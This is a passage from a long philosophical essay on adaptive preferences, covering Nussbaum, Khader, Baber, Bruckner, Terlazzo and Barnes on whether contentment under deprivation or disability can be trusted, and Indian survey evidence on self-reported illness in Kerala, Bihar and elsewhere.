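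Vasanti did eventually leave, and Nussbaum (2012) describes in a lecture how Vasanti then supported herself. She earned a little by making eyeholes for the hooks on sari tops, and her brothers lent her the money for a machine that rolls the edges of saris. She disliked depending on them, because they had families and could have stopped helping at any time. SEWA, an Indian organisation for self-employed women, helped her get a bank loan, which she used to pay her brothers back. She could also learn to read and write in SEWA's classes. Over the years she came to believe that she had a right not to be abused and a right to seek work and credit on the same terms as men. She and a friend, Kokila, began helping other battered women report their cases and goading the police to act.

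Nussbaum divides this kind of change into two stages. A woman first comes to see that her situation is bad, and then that she is a citizen with a right to something better. Vasanti had minded her situation all along and had only the second stage to go through, so her case is weak evidence that people stop minding what they lack. Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln, is closer to what Sen had in mind. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and didn't promote them. Her husband spent his wages on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. She didn't see any of this as wrong, and she didn't complain.

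Nussbaum also talked with severely malnourished women in a desert village in Andhra Pradesh that had no reliable clean water. They had apparently not thought of themselves as malnourished, or their conditions as unhealthy, until the government ran a consciousness-raising programme there. Afterwards they washed more often, kept flies off their food, and protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. An official who judged the village by its complaints would have concluded that life there was getting worse.

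These stories have an obvious weakness as evidence, because Nussbaum met the women of Andhra Pradesh after the programme and didn't observe their earlier attitudes. When she asked what had changed most, they answered almost in chorus that they were cleaner now, which may be what the programme had taught them to say. She puts more weight on the fact that such changes seem to go only one way. Women who have learned to read, or to stand up to domestic violence, don't want to go back, which by Elster's test suggests that they have learned something and not merely got used to a new situation. This is better evidence than their answer about cleanliness, though it isn't conclusive, since people also tend to value a thing more once they have it. But that tendency seems too weak to explain why hardly anyone who can read would choose to be illiterate.

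A utilitarian might hope to reach the same conclusions without a list by counting only what the economist John Harsanyi called a person's "true" preferences, those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Nussbaum objects that if this state of mind excludes Vasanti's fear and Jayamma's belief that unequal treatment is just women's lot, Harsanyi has already assumed that security and equality are good. She makes the same point about SEWA's videos, in which poor women do things that their viewers had thought impossible for women like them. The viewers gain confidence, which looks like a correction to their wants. But other videos could teach women to stay indoors all day, and deciding which change is a correction requires some view of what is good for women. So the utilitarian also needs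 something like Nussbaum's list, and writing it down lets people argue with it.

### Khader's definition

Serene Khader also thinks an account of adaptive preferences needs some idea of what is good for people. She keeps hers vague and minimal because cultures agree more about the basics of a flourishing life than about the rest. Her 2011 book, as quoted by LibreTexts, defines a preference as adaptive if it meets three conditions.

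1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it under conditions that were not conducive to her basic flourishing.
3. We do not think she would have formed it under conditions that were.

Enoch's hungry woman, who gives up meals for her husband, meets all three. Going hungry damages her health, and she formed the preference in a society where women commonly go hungry. She probably wouldn't have formed it in a society where women ate as much as they needed, since few women in such societies want to give up meals for their husbands.

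Suppose the same woman prefers pineapple to mango. She formed that preference under the same bad conditions, but it isn't adaptive, because eating pineapple does her no harm. The definition also excludes a prosperous woman's preference for risking her life in extreme sports, because she formed it in conditions that favored her flourishing. Begon uses both examples to show that neither harmful content nor a bad background is enough on its own to make a preference adaptive.

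The definition also simplifies the case of the three imaginary tenants who stopped minding the mould in different ways. If the mould is bad enough to make them ill, all three probably have adaptive preferences, however they stopped minding, because they would hardly have come to like mouldy flats if they had lived in dry ones. In a later article Khader writes of "unjust conditions" instead, which might exclude the tenant whose only misfortune was a flood.

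The condition about what someone would have wanted in a better life is hard to check, because nobody can observe that life. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of Khader's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives a different version, in which people might be persuaded to change the preference if they examined it and lived in better conditions. A practitioner can at least try this. But a preference can meet the first version and not the second. An old woman who has gone hungry all her life might never have formed the preference in a better society, and still be impossible to persuade now.

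Khader doesn't think that people with adaptive preferences lack autonomy. One of her reasons is that development workers who thought they did might encourage them simply to abandon their existing values, which she finds morally objectionable. The reviewer replies that even if it is harmful to treat a woman as lacking autonomy, that doesn't show that she has it. This seems right, but it doesn't count against Khader's definition of adaptive preferences, which doesn't mention autonomy.

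### Three errors of diagnosis

Khader warns that outsiders often see adaptive preferences where there are none. They may mistake an outside constraint for a psychological one, as with the tenant who keeps quiet because she fears eviction. A person's choices show only how she ranks the options she has, so the tenant's silence doesn't show how she would rank a dry flat at the same rent.

Outsiders may also miss a reasonable trade-off. In Khader's example, a woman has unprotected sex with her husband although she risks catching HIV. If she refuses, he may get angry, and she may lose her income and her physical safety. She values these as well as her health, and she can't have all three. A health worker who doesn't see this might conclude that she doesn't value her health or can't stand up for herself.

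It isn't clear whether such a woman has an adaptive preference. Her choice endangers her health, and she makes it in bad conditions and wouldn't make it in better ones, so it appears to fit the definition. Khader accepts that some adaptive preferences are forced trade-offs of this kind. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* argues that such trade-offs aren't adaptive preferences, and gives the example of a mother who can't feed her daughter and sees marriage to a financially stable man as the girl's only chance of survival. The reviewer similarly objects that nothing is wrong with what such people prefer, only with their options. This description is better, because a woman who takes the least bad option still wants a better one and could say so to someone she trusted. The disagreement matters less in practice, since Khader agrees that when a preference is a rational response to bad conditions,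 one should change the conditions, not the preference.

The remaining error is to mistake an unfamiliar way of flourishing for deprivation. Khader has cultural differences in mind, but Begon's work on disability gives a clear example. A deaf man who doesn't care about music may not be missing anything that matters to a good life if he gets the same sort of enjoyment from painting or from poetry in sign language. A hearing person may still think that he has resigned himself to a poorer life. An observer who makes this error will wrongly discount the other person's contentment.

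### Deliberating with the people concerned

Khader's procedure is meant to catch these errors before anyone acts on them. A practitioner who suspects that a group has adaptive preferences starts with her vague idea of flourishing and talks with the people concerned about how the preferences affect their lives. If she still has good reason to think some of the preferences are adaptive, she discusses this with them, and together they look for a way to change things. The people concerned can correct her idea of flourishing along the way.

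With the hungry woman, the practitioner might first ask how the household divides its food and what happens if a wife takes more. If her husband hits her for it, the problem is his violence, not what she wants. If she says that women need less food than men, she has made a factual mistake, which a nurse could explain. If she knows she needs more food but thinks a good wife goes without, the practitioner could discuss with her whether she would want the same for her daughter.

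The procedure relies on people wanting to flourish in most respects. Khader thinks they generally do, and that people with adaptive preferences lack this desire only in some parts of their lives. A woman who never questions her share of the food may still hide money from her husband or insist on sending her daughter to school, and a practitioner can build on that. Khader admits that some people don't want to flourish, and that her theory has difficulty with them.

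It also relies on people speaking frankly, which is a problem when the practitioner is trying to explain their silence. Nussbaum notes that what women say in the presence of oppression often differs greatly from what they say to people they trust. If a practitioner arrives with a budget and a clear idea of what she hopes to hear, people's agreement may reveal no more about what they want than their silence did. She would do better to have several conversations, some without husbands, employers or officials in the room, and to make clear that her help doesn't depend on the answers.

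### Who writes the list

The obvious objection to this view is that it is paternalistic. Women say they are content, and a philosopher or an aid worker tells them that they shouldn't be. Terlazzo's *Adaptive preferences and children's options* reports that critics think the concept of adaptive preferences unavoidably treats adults like children who don't know what is good for them.

Nussbaum first answers that oppressed people have made the same diagnosis themselves. Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, wrote from a British prison that Indians had come to accept British rule as natural and had developed the mentality of a good country-house servant. He wasn't insulting Indians or asking outsiders to decide what they should want, so the diagnosis needn't be colonialist. But his example doesn't show that outsiders are entitled to make it.

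Nussbaum drafted her list herself but revised it after discussions with academics from different cultures and with women's groups. She had given property rights little attention, partly because colleagues at her American law school mostly invoked them to attack redistribution. Women in India told her how much owning land in their own names mattered to them, and she gave property a much more prominent place. Scandinavian participants insisted on adding a relationship with animals and the natural world. Some South Asian participants thought this was a romantic distraction while people were suffering, and Nussbaum considers the question unsettled.

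People's wants influence the list, but not everyone's wants count equally. Nussbaum gives most weight to judgements that people reach when they are informed, free from intimidation and treat one another as equals. These conditions are sensible, but they overlap with the list itself. People who agree to discuss things as equals are already likely to favour equality, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the list. In a passage that Begon quotes from *The perfectionism of Nussbaum's adaptive preferences*, Terlazzo (2014) objects that people who reject items on the list won't get the respect that Nussbaum gives to people with "proper" preferences. A utilitarian may object more fundamentally that the case against counting people's preferences rests on a questionable idea of what a preference is, as *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) argues.

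### Why secure capabilities and not functionings

Nussbaum responds to the charge of paternalism mainly by arguing that a government should secure capabilities and let people decide whether to use them. For example, it should make sure that everyone can vote but leave voting optional. She compares this with religious freedom, where a state can require people to respect each other's freedom of conscience without requiring them to hold a particular faith.

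One of Nussbaum's examples is Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan who had stopped wearing the veil and regretted it. When a political lobby asked her to support compulsory veiling for all women, she strongly opposed it. She wanted to live traditionally herself but didn't want to take the choice away from anyone else. Nussbaum thinks that most women who return to traditional lives are like Khala, and that their choices are therefore no objection to the list.

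This answers much of the charge, but it brings back the original problem. LibreTexts points out that someone may have a real opportunity and not use it because she thinks it isn't open to her, or that people like her shouldn't take it. An official who respects her decision may be respecting an adaptive preference, but if he overrides it, he is being paternalistic in just the way Nussbaum wanted to avoid. The same difficulty arises when a community draws up its own list of capabilities, because people it has taught to expect little may leave off the things they lack.

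Terlazzo's thesis proposes a way to reduce the problem. On her account, any preference could be autonomous, however unattractive it looks to others, but it deserves full deference only if the person had valuable and live alternatives when she formed it. An alternative is live if she could reasonably see herself taking it, given her present values and ambitions. A dry flat in a distant town may be valuable but not live for a tenant who knows nobody there and whose whole family lives near her current home. Her refusal gives the landlord little evidence that she doesn't mind the mould. This improves on Elster's safeguard, which requires only that she was free to do otherwise.

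The charge of paternalism still has some force. Providing capabilities costs money, and if a government builds a school in a village that would rather have had the cash, it has overruled the villagers even if no child has to attend. Somebody also has to decide which alternatives are valuable, and will sometimes be wrong. Nussbaum can reply that a government also makes a choice when it does only what people now ask for, because that leaves Jayamma with her wages and the women of Andhra Pradesh with their dirty water. This is a good reason to offer people more than they ask for, but a much weaker reason to force anything on them once they have had a fair chance to try it.

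### Begon's distinction between well-being and justice

Begon thinks part of this dispute comes from treating two questions as one. A preference can be a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it without being a poor guide to what others owe her, and vice versa.

For well-being, Begon adopts Colburn's test of covert influence. Almost everyone has some preferences that fail it, so saying that an oppressed person has one isn't a special insult, and it doesn't give the state a reason to interfere. Her test for justice is whether the person had acceptable options in the parts of life where they are entitled to them. The following cases are based on her examples.

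| Preference | Guide to the person's well-being | Guide to what justice requires |
|---|---|---|
| A woman is content in a career that suits her talents better than her childhood dream did, and knows why she changed course | Reliable | Reliable |
| A deaf man with other aesthetic pleasures doesn't care about music, for a hidden reason that he would disown | Unreliable | No injustice to detect |
| A disabled woman stays away from a university that makes no effort to accommodate her | Reliable | Unreliable |
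| A deaf man doesn't care about taking part in politics, for a hidden reason that he would disown | Unreliable | Unreliable |

The disabled woman may be right that she would be miserable at that university. But the university can't cite her absence as evidence that disabled people don't need higher education, or that she freely gave it up. Begon says the same about someone who faces prejudice from employers and deliberately learns to care more about hobbies than about work. Elster would call this character planning. It may be the best thing for that person to do, but it doesn't make the employers' behaviour fairer.

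Begon also considers someone who has so fully absorbed the idea that education is not for people like her that she would stand by it even if she knew where it came from. This person passes Colburn's test, and Begon accepts that she may be the best judge of her own interests as things stand. But her acceptance of her situation still does not show what she is owed.

The remedy depends on the case. If the disabled woman would go to an accessible university, the state should make one available and ask people like her what it should provide. Someone who thinks that education isn't for her may need more than access, such as conversation and the example of others like her who have done well at university.

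Begon's distinction won't help people who think justice consists only in satisfying people's interests, because for them a reliable guide to someone's interests is also a reliable guide to what she is owed. Others can use it to sort out the disagreement about the muted population, where 85% or 70% of silent people were content, depending on whether those who no longer mind the mould count as content. If those tenants know why they stopped minding and stand by it, 85% of silent people may be doing well by their own standards. Even then, only 70% have what they are owed if tenants are entitled to homes that don't make them ill.

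## The view that adapted contentment deserves respect

The tenant who can see the mould and no longer minds it might be annoyed to have her contentment doubted, since she is an adult and knows what her bedroom looks like. Elster may distrust her contentment because of how she came by it, and Sen distrusts it because of the mould itself. Several philosophers are more inclined to believe her, or at least wouldn't accept either reason for doubting her.

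### Choosing the best of a bad lot

The philosopher Harriet Baber doubts that many such people have changed their preferences. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* she argues that most of the poor women in the literature on adaptive preferences never came to prefer deprivation. They believed, usually with good reason, that they couldn't get anything better, and they chose the best option they had.

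Baber's argument depends on separating preference from desire. A desire is for one thing, while a preference compares two, so someone can prefer a damp flat to the street without desiring it. Baber also treats a preference as a disposition. A person prefers one thing to another if she would choose it after due deliberation, given all the relevant information. She needn't feel anything, and she may not know she has the preference. In this sense, a student who takes Spanish because she has never heard of Sanskrit prefers Sanskrit if she would have chosen it had she known about it.

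By this definition the fox always preferred the grapes, because he would have jumped for them at any time if they had come within reach. He only stopped yearning for them. Baber writes out the fox's ranking, along with those of two women Nussbaum met in India: Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln, and Vasanti, whose husband abused her.

| | Fox | Jayamma | Vasanti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Grapes, no frustration | A better job, no frustration | A home and no beatings |
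| Middle | No grapes, no frustration | Her present job, no frustration | A home and occasional beatings |
| Worst | No grapes, frustration | Her present job, frustration | No home and no beatings |

The fox and Jayamma couldn't get their best option, so they did as well as they could by not dwelling on it. Vasanti wrongly thought she was in the same position. Her family was willing to take her back, contrary to custom, and once she knew this, she left her husband. A utilitarian who counts preferences can therefore explain what is wrong with Jayamma's life without a list of capabilities, because she would prefer a better job and doesn't have one.

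Baber uses her own diet to explain why improving a life is better than adjusting to it. She has trained herself to walk past the cheese in the supermarket and no longer craves it. She would still be better off if someone invented a convincing low-calorie Stilton, because she would choose it over tofu. If only felt desires counted, losing the craving would be as good as getting the cheese. By the same reasoning, the fox loses something if the official gives the grapes to someone else, because he would still have chosen them.

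Preferences do sometimes change. Baber's example is the 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, where the hostages grew attached to the robbers and rejected help from the authorities. One hostage, Kristin Ehnmark, telephoned the prime minister and begged him to let her leave with the robbers. Nussbaum's subjects, by contrast, took better options when they came within reach, and Baber infers that they had preferred those options all along.

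That inference is weaker than it looks, because Elster's fox would also take the grapes if he could reach them. Elster thinks that adaptation typically reverses when the constraint goes away, so he would also expect Jayamma to accept a better job. His disagreement with this argument is largely about whether to call her earlier resignation a change of preference.

The disagreement has practical consequences. If Jayamma needs only better options, money and public goods such as roads, electricity and policing will help her. Baber thinks consciousness-raising programmes are wasteful and humiliating. Yet the villagers in Andhra Pradesh began to demand clean water after such a programme. Baber thinks it taught them what was available and feasible. It may also have changed what they thought they deserved. We can't tell from Nussbaum's account which change mattered, because the villagers got the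 information and the encouragement together.

Baber's argument defends people who adapt to their circumstances more than it defends their contentment. If Baber is right, Jayamma's silence shows that she has sensibly given up hoping for better pay, and anyone who could raise her wages would still have good reason to.

### Bruckner's appeal to the person's own judgement

*In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) accepts that people's preferences often change to fit their options, but argues that many of the resulting preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. Someone who prefers a thing ordinarily has some reason to pursue it, though other reasons may outweigh that one. Past choices and available options influence all kinds of preferences, and Bruckner sees no general reason to drop this presumption for adaptive ones.

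He still needs to separate the good cases from the bad, and he does this by asking what the person thinks of her own preference on reflection. Suppose a tremor ends a surgeon's career, and she moves into general practice and comes to prefer it. If she stands by that preference after thinking it over, it is worth pursuing. A clerk who missed a promotion and now despises managers might feel embarrassed by his contempt when he thinks it over, in which case he lacks the surgeon's reason to act on his attitude.

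Elster would ask whether the surgeon changed without realising it. Bruckner doesn't need to know, which is a practical advantage, because an observer can ask the surgeon what she thinks of her preference now but can hardly reconstruct how it formed. Bruckner also resists the view that someone who aims very low to avoid frustration has wasted her life. A critic who says so would need a standard for what she should have wanted, such as one based on her talents, and Bruckner thinks her own judgement matters more.

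The difficulty is deciding how much reflection to require. If a moment's thought is enough, people could endorse inconsistent preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. If they must first learn everything relevant about the alternatives, hardly anyone's preferences will pass, even among prosperous people whom nobody suspects of adaptation. Bruckner wants a standard between these two but acknowledges that he hasn't worked it out.

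### Whether adaptation is ever the problem

Dorsey (2018) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, it can't be because they are adaptive. He doesn't say whether they are troubling.

Two imaginary cases make this plausible. Two women live on bread and tea. One took to the diet when she became poor and no longer misses anything else, while the other is rich and has always liked it. If the diet is making them ill, it is bad for both of them, and the poor woman's illness is no worse because her taste adapted. If they were healthy, her adaptation would seem as harmless as Nussbaum's loss of interest in becoming an opera singer. People are probably troubled by the poor woman's health or her poverty rather than her adaptation. If Dorsey is right, philosophers who revise their theories of well-being or justice to deal with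 adaptation are reacting to the wrong feature of the case.

The landlord whose tenant stopped minding damp because he let only damp flats looks like a counterexample to Dorsey's view. If she had always liked damp, her indifference might have been a fair defence for him. A defender of Dorsey could reply that the landlord's fault was failing to provide the dry flat he owed her, and that he would owe it even if she had never adapted. This reply works if tenants have a right to dry flats. It is less convincing for things that people are owed only if they want them, because a landlord could escape such an obligation by getting his tenants used to going without.

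The history of a preference also matters to anyone who uses contentment as evidence. Dorsey could agree, since this claim concerns what an observer can learn from a preference and leaves open whether anything is wrong with the preference itself.

### Terlazzo on before and after

Terlazzo argued that alternatives must be live as well as valuable. She also holds that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person when judged from one point in time and bad when judged from another. She considers transformative experiences, which change what people care about in ways they can't fully foresee.

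Suppose a girl's parents take her out of school at twelve to learn weaving, the family trade. She hates it at first, but by forty she is proud of her work and would not want any other life. A charity now offers to train her as a teacher. On an invented scale of how well her life goes for her, continuing to weave might score 7 and starting again as a teacher might score 4, since she no longer cares about books and would miss the loom. If she had stayed at school and become a teacher in her twenties, her life might have scored 9, because she would have grown to love teaching.

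Weaving is therefore better for the woman at forty than the teaching job, and an official who moved her to a classroom for her own good would harm her. But leaving school was still bad for her at twelve, and her later contentment doesn't change that or give her parents a reason to take her younger sister out of school.

It is hard to compare the 9 with the 7. The weaver would put her own life first, and so would the teacher she might have become, so neither ranking can settle which life goes better. Settling that requires comparing how well each life satisfies the wants that go with it, which is like comparing the well-being of two different people. Terlazzo thinks her claims hold on all the most widely defended accounts of well-being. Even so, an observer who can't make such comparisons could accept that the two judgements may differ and still not know whether they do in the weaver's case.

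The purpose of the judgement also matters. In *Adaptive preferences* (2015), Terlazzo distinguishes accounts of adaptive preferences meant to explain well-being from political accounts meant to help reduce oppression. An official deciding how to treat the weaver mainly needs to know what is good for her now, while one deciding whether girls may leave school at twelve needs to know what would be good for them from the start.

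### Disability and reported quality of life

Many disabled people say that their lives are good, and many outsiders don't believe them. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 disabled people to find out why such reports differ so much from what observers expect. The interviews were semi-structured, following a plan but letting people answer in their own way. This suits a study that looks for explanations, but it can't show how common such reports are among disabled people in general. Of the respondents with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said that their quality of life was good or excellent, and nearly 46% did not.

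In a 1994 study cited in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999), 86% of people paralysed in all four limbs by an injury high in the spinal cord (high-level quadriplegia) rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17% of the emergency doctors, nurses and technicians who treated such patients thought they would give that rating if they had the same injury. Another study compared 190 physically disabled people with 195 people who weren't disabled and found no difference in life satisfaction, frustration or mood. The campaign group Not Dead Yet compiled these findings with Gill's advice to argue against assisted suicide, so it may have left out less favourable ones.

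The gap between 86% and 17% doesn't show who is mistaken. The staff may have imagined the weeks after an accident, which they see at work, rather than an ordinary day ten years later. The patients may have judged "average" by comparing themselves with other patients. Or, as with the weaver, the patients' lives may be good given what they want now, even though the staff would be right to dread losing what they themselves want.

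The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes rejects the suggestion that such reports merely show how well people adapt to misfortune. According to Lim's *Review of Elizabeth Barnes' The Minority Body*, she holds that a physical disability is a "mere difference", in itself neutral for a person's overall well-being. Someone who replies that disabled people believe this only because they have adapted is assuming part of what he is trying to prove. By Khader's definition, a deaf woman's wish to stay deaf is adaptive only if being deaf is inconsistent with basic flourishing. That is the point in dispute, and her testimony is some of the evidence on it, so the critic can't dismiss her testimony by calling her preference adaptive.

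He could switch to Elster's definition, which doesn't mention flourishing, but then he would have to show that she came to think less of hearing because it was out of reach. A woman deaf from birth who never longed to hear doesn't obviously fit that description.

Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, also objects that the adaptation story proves too much. A gay man who says he is happy to be gay has also lived with something that he couldn't change and that other people looked down on. One could tell the same story about him, or about a woman who is glad to be a woman, and most people would now think this absurd. So being able to tell the story about a disabled person is no evidence that it is true. In her later work, Barnes argues that people who dismiss disabled people's testimony often commit testimonial injustice, giving a speaker less credibility because of prejudice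 against her group.

In *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, Marsh (2019) agrees with much of this but thinks the testimony supports some claims better than others. A disabled person who says she is happy and values being disabled is talking about things she knows well, and refusing to believe her seems unjust. But if she says her disability doesn't make her worse off than she would otherwise have been, she is comparing her life with one she may never have lived. Marsh thinks he himself would have been less happy as a lawyer in Australia than as a philosopher in Minnesota, but admits he probably doesn't know. Someone who lost her hearing as an adult can make the comparison with more authority, though going deaf may have been hard for her even if being deaf is not.

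Marsh thinks individual testimony is weakest when someone claims that disabled people in general are no worse off than others, or would be no worse off in a just society. One reason is that disabled people disagree. Ellen Painter Dollar, whose bones break easily, says that her disorder is not good, however much wisdom has come from living with it. Marsh also cites a study of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, in which 58% did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. This doesn't quite show that they thought their lives were bad, since people who have enjoyed a long life sometimes make the same decision. Still, anyone who asks others to believe disabled people's testimony should also believe those who say they are unhappy.

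The disagreement is also evidence against the idea that disabled people get used to anything. If they did, Dollar would presumably have got used to her fractures. Some people's contentment may still be a product of adaptation, because the contented and the discontented are mostly different people with different conditions. But a critic has to explain why adaptation would make one group content and not the other.

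*What is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?* restates the opposing view as the claim that a person is likely to be worse off, all things considered, with a disability than without one. This is harder to refute with testimony than the stronger claim Barnes criticises, that disability makes people worse off intrinsically or automatically. A single flourishing wheelchair user is a problem for the stronger claim but not for the claim about likelihood, which has to be tested by comparing groups, or the same people before and after they became disabled. Such comparisons usually rely on people's ratings of their own lives. A critic who thinks those ratings reflect adaptation will not accept a favourable result, but he needs a reason other than his belief that disability is bad.

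### People whose judgement has adapted too

Enoch's hungry woman is that critic's best example. If asked to reflect on her preference for going without food, she will wholeheartedly endorse it, so the preference seems to pass Bruckner's test. Colburn's idea of covert influence helps explain what may have gone wrong. If her society has given her a want whose real explanation she can't see, it may also have covertly shaped the judgement she uses to approve of that want. Reflecting again won't help, because she will use the same judgement.

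Bruckner's defenders can reply that everyone's judgements have a history, so if a history of adaptation were enough to disqualify a judgement, it would disqualify everyone's. The well-fed philosopher who thinks the woman should eat more also learned his values somewhere, and he has his own reasons to be comfortable with them. Marsh similarly argues that the common grounds for doubting disabled people who say they are happy would cast doubt on everyone's well-being.

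This is a good answer to someone who distrusts all adapted judgements, but it doesn't show that they all deserve equal trust, because they may differ in how they respond to circumstances. If the hungry woman would approve of her share of the food whatever it was, her approval is no evidence that the share is enough. It is better evidence if she would object to a smaller share, or if she already complains that her mother-in-law gets the best vegetables. The same test should apply to the philosopher's approval of his own life.

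Baber would ask what the woman would choose if she knew more. Surveys in which women say that a husband may beat his wife raise a similar problem. In one that Baber cites, 96% of women in Rwanda said this could be justified. She suggests that many respondents were reporting their local code of conduct rather than endorsing it, because people who know of only one code may not distinguish what it permits from what is right. In Nigeria, the share of women who said wife-beating was all right fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013, and across several countries, women with more education and household wealth were the most likely to reject it. Baber takes this as a sign that they had learned how other people live.

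The figures fit her explanation, but they would also fit a real change in values. They compare different years and different groups of women, so they can't show what any particular woman would have said if she had learned about other codes and nothing else had changed. Baber accepts that some women might still prefer subordination even knowing all the relevant facts and alternatives. Her theory implies that such a woman is better off getting what she prefers, so if the hungry woman is one of them, a second helping she would refuse doesn't improve her life.

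Many philosophers who think that well-being depends on a person's attitudes try to avoid this result by idealizing those attitudes. They count what the woman would favour if she were autonomous, or fully informed, instead of what she favours now. *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) argues that it is a mistake to erase or replace her attitudes in this way, and that a theory can count people's attitudes as they are without restricting their well-being to the satisfaction of their adaptive ones.

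The hungry woman shows how that might be possible. She approves of going without, but she probably also dislikes feeling dizzy at the well, enjoys food at weddings and wants to live to see her grandchildren. These attitudes are as much her own as her approval, and her hunger frustrates all of them. An observer can therefore say that more food would be good for her in several ways, without appealing to the preferences of an imaginary woman who grew up somewhere better. He can also tell her this, and she may recognise it as true. Khader's practitioner looks for wants like these when she talks with people about their lives.

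This reply fails for someone whose adaptation is complete. Suppose that the woman has also stopped minding the dizziness, no longer enjoys food and doesn't care how long she lives. A subjectivist who counts only her actual attitudes then has no grounds for saying that she would be better off eating. He could follow Terlazzo and say that her earlier self would have been better off growing up in a different household. Dorsey's position allows the more direct answer that starvation is bad for her whatever she thinks of it, but anyone who gives it is again judging her by what she lacks.

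## Do people in bad conditions notice and report what is wrong?

Illness is useful for studying noticing, the first of the four links between a bad condition and a recorded complaint, because a doctor or an instrument can sometimes establish whether someone who says she is well really is. There is no such check when a woman says she is content with her share of the food.

In *Health* (2002), an editorial in the medical journal *BMJ*, Sen accepts that nobody can overrule a patient about pain, since a person who feels no pain has none. But much illness is painless, and people judge many symptoms by what they see around them. Someone who grows up where everybody coughs and nobody sees a doctor may think coughing is normal, even if a doctor could have prevented it.

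### Kerala and Bihar

Sen's main evidence is a comparison between Indian states. Kerala had the country's highest literacy rate and highest life expectancy, at about 74 years. It also had by far the highest rate of reported illness. The difference remained between people of the same age, so Kerala's older population doesn't fully explain it. Bihar had low life expectancy, poor schools and few medical facilities, but its people reported some of the least illness in India. Ranked from highest to lowest, the states were in almost the same order for reported illness as for life expectancy.

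People in Bihar reported less illness than people in Kerala, and Americans report more of the same illnesses than either group. Judged by these reports alone, Bihar would seem the healthiest of the three places and the United States the least healthy. Sen argues that many people in Bihar were ill without realising it, because they had little education and few doctors to tell them which conditions were treatable. In his view, medical care both reduces illness and makes people more aware of the illness they still have.

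The pattern has lasted, according to Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017). In *Morbidity in India since 1944*, they found that Kerala ranked at the top for reported illness in the national surveys from 1973–74 to 2014, while Bihar was usually well below the average. Reported illness has also risen. In Indian towns, the number of people per 1,000 who reported an ailment in the previous 15 days rose from 54 in the 1995–96 survey to 118 in 2014. The statistical office suggested that people had become more conscious of their health. Srinivasan and colleagues call this speculation, because the earlier survey covered a whole year and the later one only January to June, so the season could account for some of the rise.

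People in Kerala may also report more illness because medicine keeps more sick people alive there. A diabetic who survives to 60 in Kerala can report the disease at that age, while one who dies at 50 in Bihar can't. Comparing people of the same age doesn't remove this difference. Kerala's longer lives therefore don't prove that its people have less illness at any given time, and some of the extra illness they report may be real.

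In a 1944 survey in Singur, near Calcutta, widows reported far less ill health than widowers. The survey took place the year after the Bengal famine, and Lal and Seal published the results in 1949. Unlike a comparison between states, it compared people living in the same area, so distance from a clinic is unlikely to explain the difference in their answers. The difference fits Sen's view that people who expect little for themselves report little wrong, but the answers alone can't show that the widows were in worse health. The results may also depend on who answered. In the 2014 survey, one member of the household, usually its head, answered for everyone. Srinivasan and colleagues found that the odds of a reported ailment were about 1.7 times as high when people answered for themselves. If relatives spoke for some of the Singur widows, some of the widows' ailments may have gone unreported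 because the relatives didn't notice them.

### Schooling and money

In *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) used three national surveys from the 1990s and 2004 and found that people with no schooling reported more illness than educated people did. We might expect them to report less if a lack of education kept people from noticing illness. The odds that a person with no schooling reported any illness were 1.49 times the odds for the most educated (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 1.56). For example, if 14% of the educated reported an illness, about 20% of the unschooled would. For sickness in the previous 15 days, the odds ratio was about 2.5.

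Subramanian and colleagues concluded that researchers should be less dismissive of what people in poor countries say about their health. Disadvantaged people would be expected to have more illness, and in these surveys they reported more.

The 2014 survey, which covered 333,104 people, shows both patterns. Srinivasan and colleagues ran a regression that adjusted for age, sex, religion, caste, household spending and other factors. People with more than 12 years of schooling were less likely to have a reported ailment than people with no schooling (0.59 times the odds). But in the same regression, people in Bihar were also less likely to have one than people in Kerala, India's best-educated state (0.32 times the odds).

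Richer people often report more illness, which complicates this further. In the 2014 data the difference was small, about two percentage points between the highest-spending fifth of households and the lowest. An earlier study of Kerala by Dilip, described by Srinivasan and colleagues, found that people in the highest spending group were 41% more likely to report an illness than those in the lowest. *Morbidity Profiles of Kerala and All-India* (Suryanarayana, 2008) also found that the rich generally reported more illness, though not uniformly.

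Rich people may report more illness partly because they can afford to see a doctor about a headache, and the doctor then finds something else. But they may also have more of certain diseases. Prinja, Jeyashree and colleagues (2015) examined this possibility with data from Bihar and Kerala in *Wealth related inequalities in self reported morbidity*. When a country starts to get richer, its wealthier people are often the first to eat more and move less, and so the first to develop chronic diseases such as diabetes. If that is what happened, the rich were reporting accurately.

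In *Distribution of self-reported health in India*, Patnaik, Sane and colleagues (2023) divided India into 102 regions and found that higher income went with better self-reported health in only 40% of the country.

Sen's pattern does appear among some of the poorest people in Kerala itself. Among the Paniya, a tribe in Wayanad district, 84% of households fall below the poverty line, compared with 38% of the other households in the comparison. Yet the Paniya reported an average of 6.6 episodes of illness a year, while the others reported 8.5. *Is the “good” self-reported health of Paniya tribes (Wayanad, Kerala, India) misleading?* concludes that it probably is. That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on the expectation that the Paniya's poverty and bad sanitation make them ill, rather than on a separate count of their illnesses.

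### Reports checked against measurements

A more direct test is to ask people about a disease and then examine the same people for it. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) did this with a 2010 survey of 1,149 people aged 45 to 85 in four Indian states. Interviewers asked whether a health professional had ever told them that they had high blood pressure, and survey staff took three readings. The readings showed that 43% had high blood pressure, but only 17% said they had ever been diagnosed with it. The results differed greatly between states.

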